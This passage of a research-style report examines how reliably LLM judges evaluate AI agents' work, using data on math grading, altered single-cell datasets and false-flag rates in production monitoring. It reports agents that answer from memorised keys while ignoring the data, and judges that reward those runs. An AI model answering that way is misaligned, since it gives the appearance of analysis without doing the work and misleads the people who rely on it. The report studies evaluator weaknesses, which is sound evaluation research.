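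That estimate depends on only three attempts. The 95% interval for the share of jointly failed attempts that were correct runs from 3% to 26%. The human labelers also disagreed on some attempts, matching on 93.2% of those that neither found unclear. The researchers repaired eight faulty tasks because of the audit, so the final evaluators may be better than these figures suggest. Even so, the constructed test could hardly have predicted the false fails, because it contained no correct work by an agent.

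### Student and model-written solutions

A judge's accuracy can depend on who wrote the solution, even when the problem and rubric stay the same. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 solutions that high-school students wrote in mathematics exams. They also had language models of varying ability pose as students and write 224 solutions to the same 14 problems. Experts graded both sets. Four judges then scored each solution using the problem, a reference solution and a rubric.

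| Judge | Exact score, model-written | Exact score, student | Off by 2 or more points, model-written | Off by 2 or more points, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four judges did worse on the students' work. Vague rubrics don't fully explain this, because a second expert who regraded 50 student solutions gave the same score as the first on 82% of them and never differed by two points or more.

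Mao and colleagues also tested whether the students' writing style caused the misgrading. They took 72 student solutions that Gemini had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the reasoning. Gemini still misgraded 64 of them by at least two points, and some of the other eight might have improved if it had regraded the original text. Surface form therefore seems to explain little of the problem in these cases. However, this assumes that the rewriting preserved every mistake, since otherwise the correct grade could have changed.

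The content of the mistakes may matter more. Errors in the model-written solutions fell into tighter clusters and were easier for a separate language model to predict. On average, it gave the most likely part of the next step a probability of 0.33 in model-written errors and 0.11 in student errors. The researchers matched the two sets by problem but not by mistake, so the model-written solutions could be easier to grade because their mistakes are simpler, not because a model wrote them.

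"Synthetic" here means complete solutions written by language models, with no planted errors, which differs from its meaning elsewhere in the literature on judges. These solutions are closer to agent attempts than to a perturbation suite, so the results do not show that agent attempts are harder to judge than planted errors. They do suggest that a judge validated on one author's mistakes may not handle another's. Validating a judge on planted errors from a single model could carry the same risk if those errors are more uniform than the ones agents make.

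### Agents that work from altered data

Testers can combine features of both tests by altering the data an agent works from and leaving its attempt alone. Zhang and Li did this with 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell biology, each of which an agent answers by analysing data files. They chose questions whose answer a simple statistic could determine, then made three new versions of each dataset:

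- A neutral version shuffles the data and renames labels without changing the answer.
- A withdrawn version removes the evidence for the answer.
- A reversed version makes the data support a different option.

One question asks which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in a human tendon. The original data support PECAM1. For the withdrawn version, the researchers deleted PECAM1. For the reversed version, they swapped its values with those of another option, PAX7, so that the data supported PAX7 instead. They recomputed the statistic on every file to confirm each change.

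This gives the testers a known right answer, as in a synthetic suite, while the agent still chooses its own method and makes its own mistakes. The testers can also use the pairs to check whether an answer came from the data. Three Claude models answered 95% of the original questions correctly, and 83% when they had no data. Only 41% of their runs met all three conditions: they gave the right answer, responded when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed.

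Zhang and Li used the same runs to test two judges. They gave each judge the original answer key and a shortened record of each agent's work, without saying that the data might be altered. They calculated how often a run that followed the reversed data outscored one that did not. This fraction would be near 1 for a judge that rewarded use of the data and 0.5 for one whose scores did not depend on it.

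| Evaluator | Usual instructions | Told that matching the key is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| The benchmark's answer check | 0.11 | not applicable |

Under the usual instructions, both judges nearly always preferred the run that ignored the data and repeated the outdated answer. They could see the agent's analysis but still followed the answer key, much like the fixed answer check. If the rubric only requires a match with the key, their scores are defensible and the error is in the key. But the judges did much better on the same runs when their instructions stressed the evidence, so the record usually contained enough information to tell the runs apart.

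The design works only for questions that a single statistic can settle. Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions met that condition, and the researchers dropped four of those because the original data did not support the official answer. The altered data also determine only the right answer, not whether an agent's analysis was sound, and an agent might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-known biology. A judge that grades methods or reports would still need expert labels for them.

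### When failures are rare

Even if a judge's error rates are the same on real work as on synthetic variants, most of its flags can be wrong when real faults are rare. Suppose one output in 1,000 is faulty, and a judge flags every faulty output and 1% of correct ones. In a million outputs, it flags 1,000 faulty ones and 9,990 correct ones, so only 9% of its flags are right. On a test suite in which half the pieces contain planted errors, the same judge would have a balanced accuracy of 0.995, and 99% of its flags would be right.

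Rohlfs and colleagues encountered this problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI products for schools. Each of its judges looks for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or a mishandled safety concern, and the flags go to human analysts. Over six months, the judges flagged about 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations. A second model did not confirm 94% of these flags. That model may have been wrong about some of them, but the analysts could not usefully review so many flags.

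The team tested 21 judges on 2,482 synthetic cases based on the products' ordinary uses and unusual situations. It also wrote 570 examples of severe failures. The original judges caught nearly all of these, with a median of 100% and a minimum of 73.3%. But only 24 of their 4,002 flags on the broader set were right (0.6%). Testing only on the severe failures would have missed the judges' main fault, which was false flags.

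To reduce false alarms, the team narrowed many rubrics to cover only clear failures and chose a model for each judge. For most judges, it also required several runs, up to five, to agree before flagging a case. The new versions raised 88 flags on the broader set, and 43 of them (48.9%) were correct. They also caught all 570 severe failures.

The number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43 on the same cases. Either the original judges missed failures that the new ones caught, or the first review, which relied partly on fixed rules, wrongly dismissed some of the original judges' flags. The team also used these cases to choose the new settings, so the 48.9% is probably higher than it would be on new cases. It will not hold in ordinary use if real failures are rarer there than in the test set.

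Catching every severe failure doesn't show that the judges still catch moderate ones. If a judge flags a moderate failure on 80% of runs, and the runs are independent, five runs will all flag it only 33% of the time. Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the judges may miss fewer moderate failures than this implies, but the severe examples can't be used to measure how many.

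### Predicting false passes from a suite

Testers can check directly whether a suite's results carry over. They label a sample of faulty agent attempts by type of error, and then weight the judge's miss rate for each type by how common that type is:

predicted false-pass rate = sum over all types of (share of faulty attempts × miss rate when planted)

This invented example has three types of error.

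| Type of error | Share of real faulty attempts | Missed when planted | Contribution to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 50% | 5% | 2.5 points |
| Missing step | 30% | 10% | 3.0 points |
| Unsupported claim | 20% | 60% | 12.0 points |
| All types | 100% | | 17.5% |

A suite with equal numbers of the three types would give an average miss rate of 25%. Weighting the types by their frequency in real attempts corrects for the suite's artificial mix. Even after weighting, the rarest type accounts for more than two-thirds of the predicted false passes.

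If experts find that the judge passes 30% of the faulty attempts, sampling error could explain the difference from the prediction when the sample is small. With 6 false passes in 20 faulty attempts, the 95% interval runs from 15% to 52%, which includes the prediction. With 30 in 100, it runs from 22% to 40%, which excludes it. The prediction is also uncertain, because if the 60% miss rate came from only 20 planted claims, its interval would be 39% to 78%, which would put the prediction between about 13% and 21%.

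If sampling error cannot explain the gap and the labels are sound, the real attempts contain something that the suite lacks. This may be a type of error that nobody planted and that the labelers placed in the nearest existing category. To raise the miss rate to 30%, this type would have to make up about 15% of the faulty attempts if the judge always missed it, or about 38% if the judge missed it half the time.

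The real errors may also be subtler than planted errors of the same type. In this example, subtler unsupported claims could not explain the whole gap, because the predicted rate would rise only to 25.5% even if the judge missed every one of them. The judge must also be missing other errors more often than it does in the suite. The calculation assumes one error per attempt. Attempts with several errors should be easier to catch, which would lower the prediction and widen the gap. The best way to find out which explanation is right is to read the faulty attempts that the judge passed. The testers can then plant the errors that the suite lacks in its next version.

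Until they have done this, they should not use the suite's miss rates to correct an agent's score. Suppose 60% of an agent's attempts are correct, and the judge passes all of those and 30% of the rest. The measured pass rate is 72%. Correcting it with the suite's predicted false-pass rate of 17.5% gives 66%, which is still six points too high. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead combines many judge verdicts with a small set of expert labels on the evaluated model's own responses, so the labels reflect the errors that model makes.
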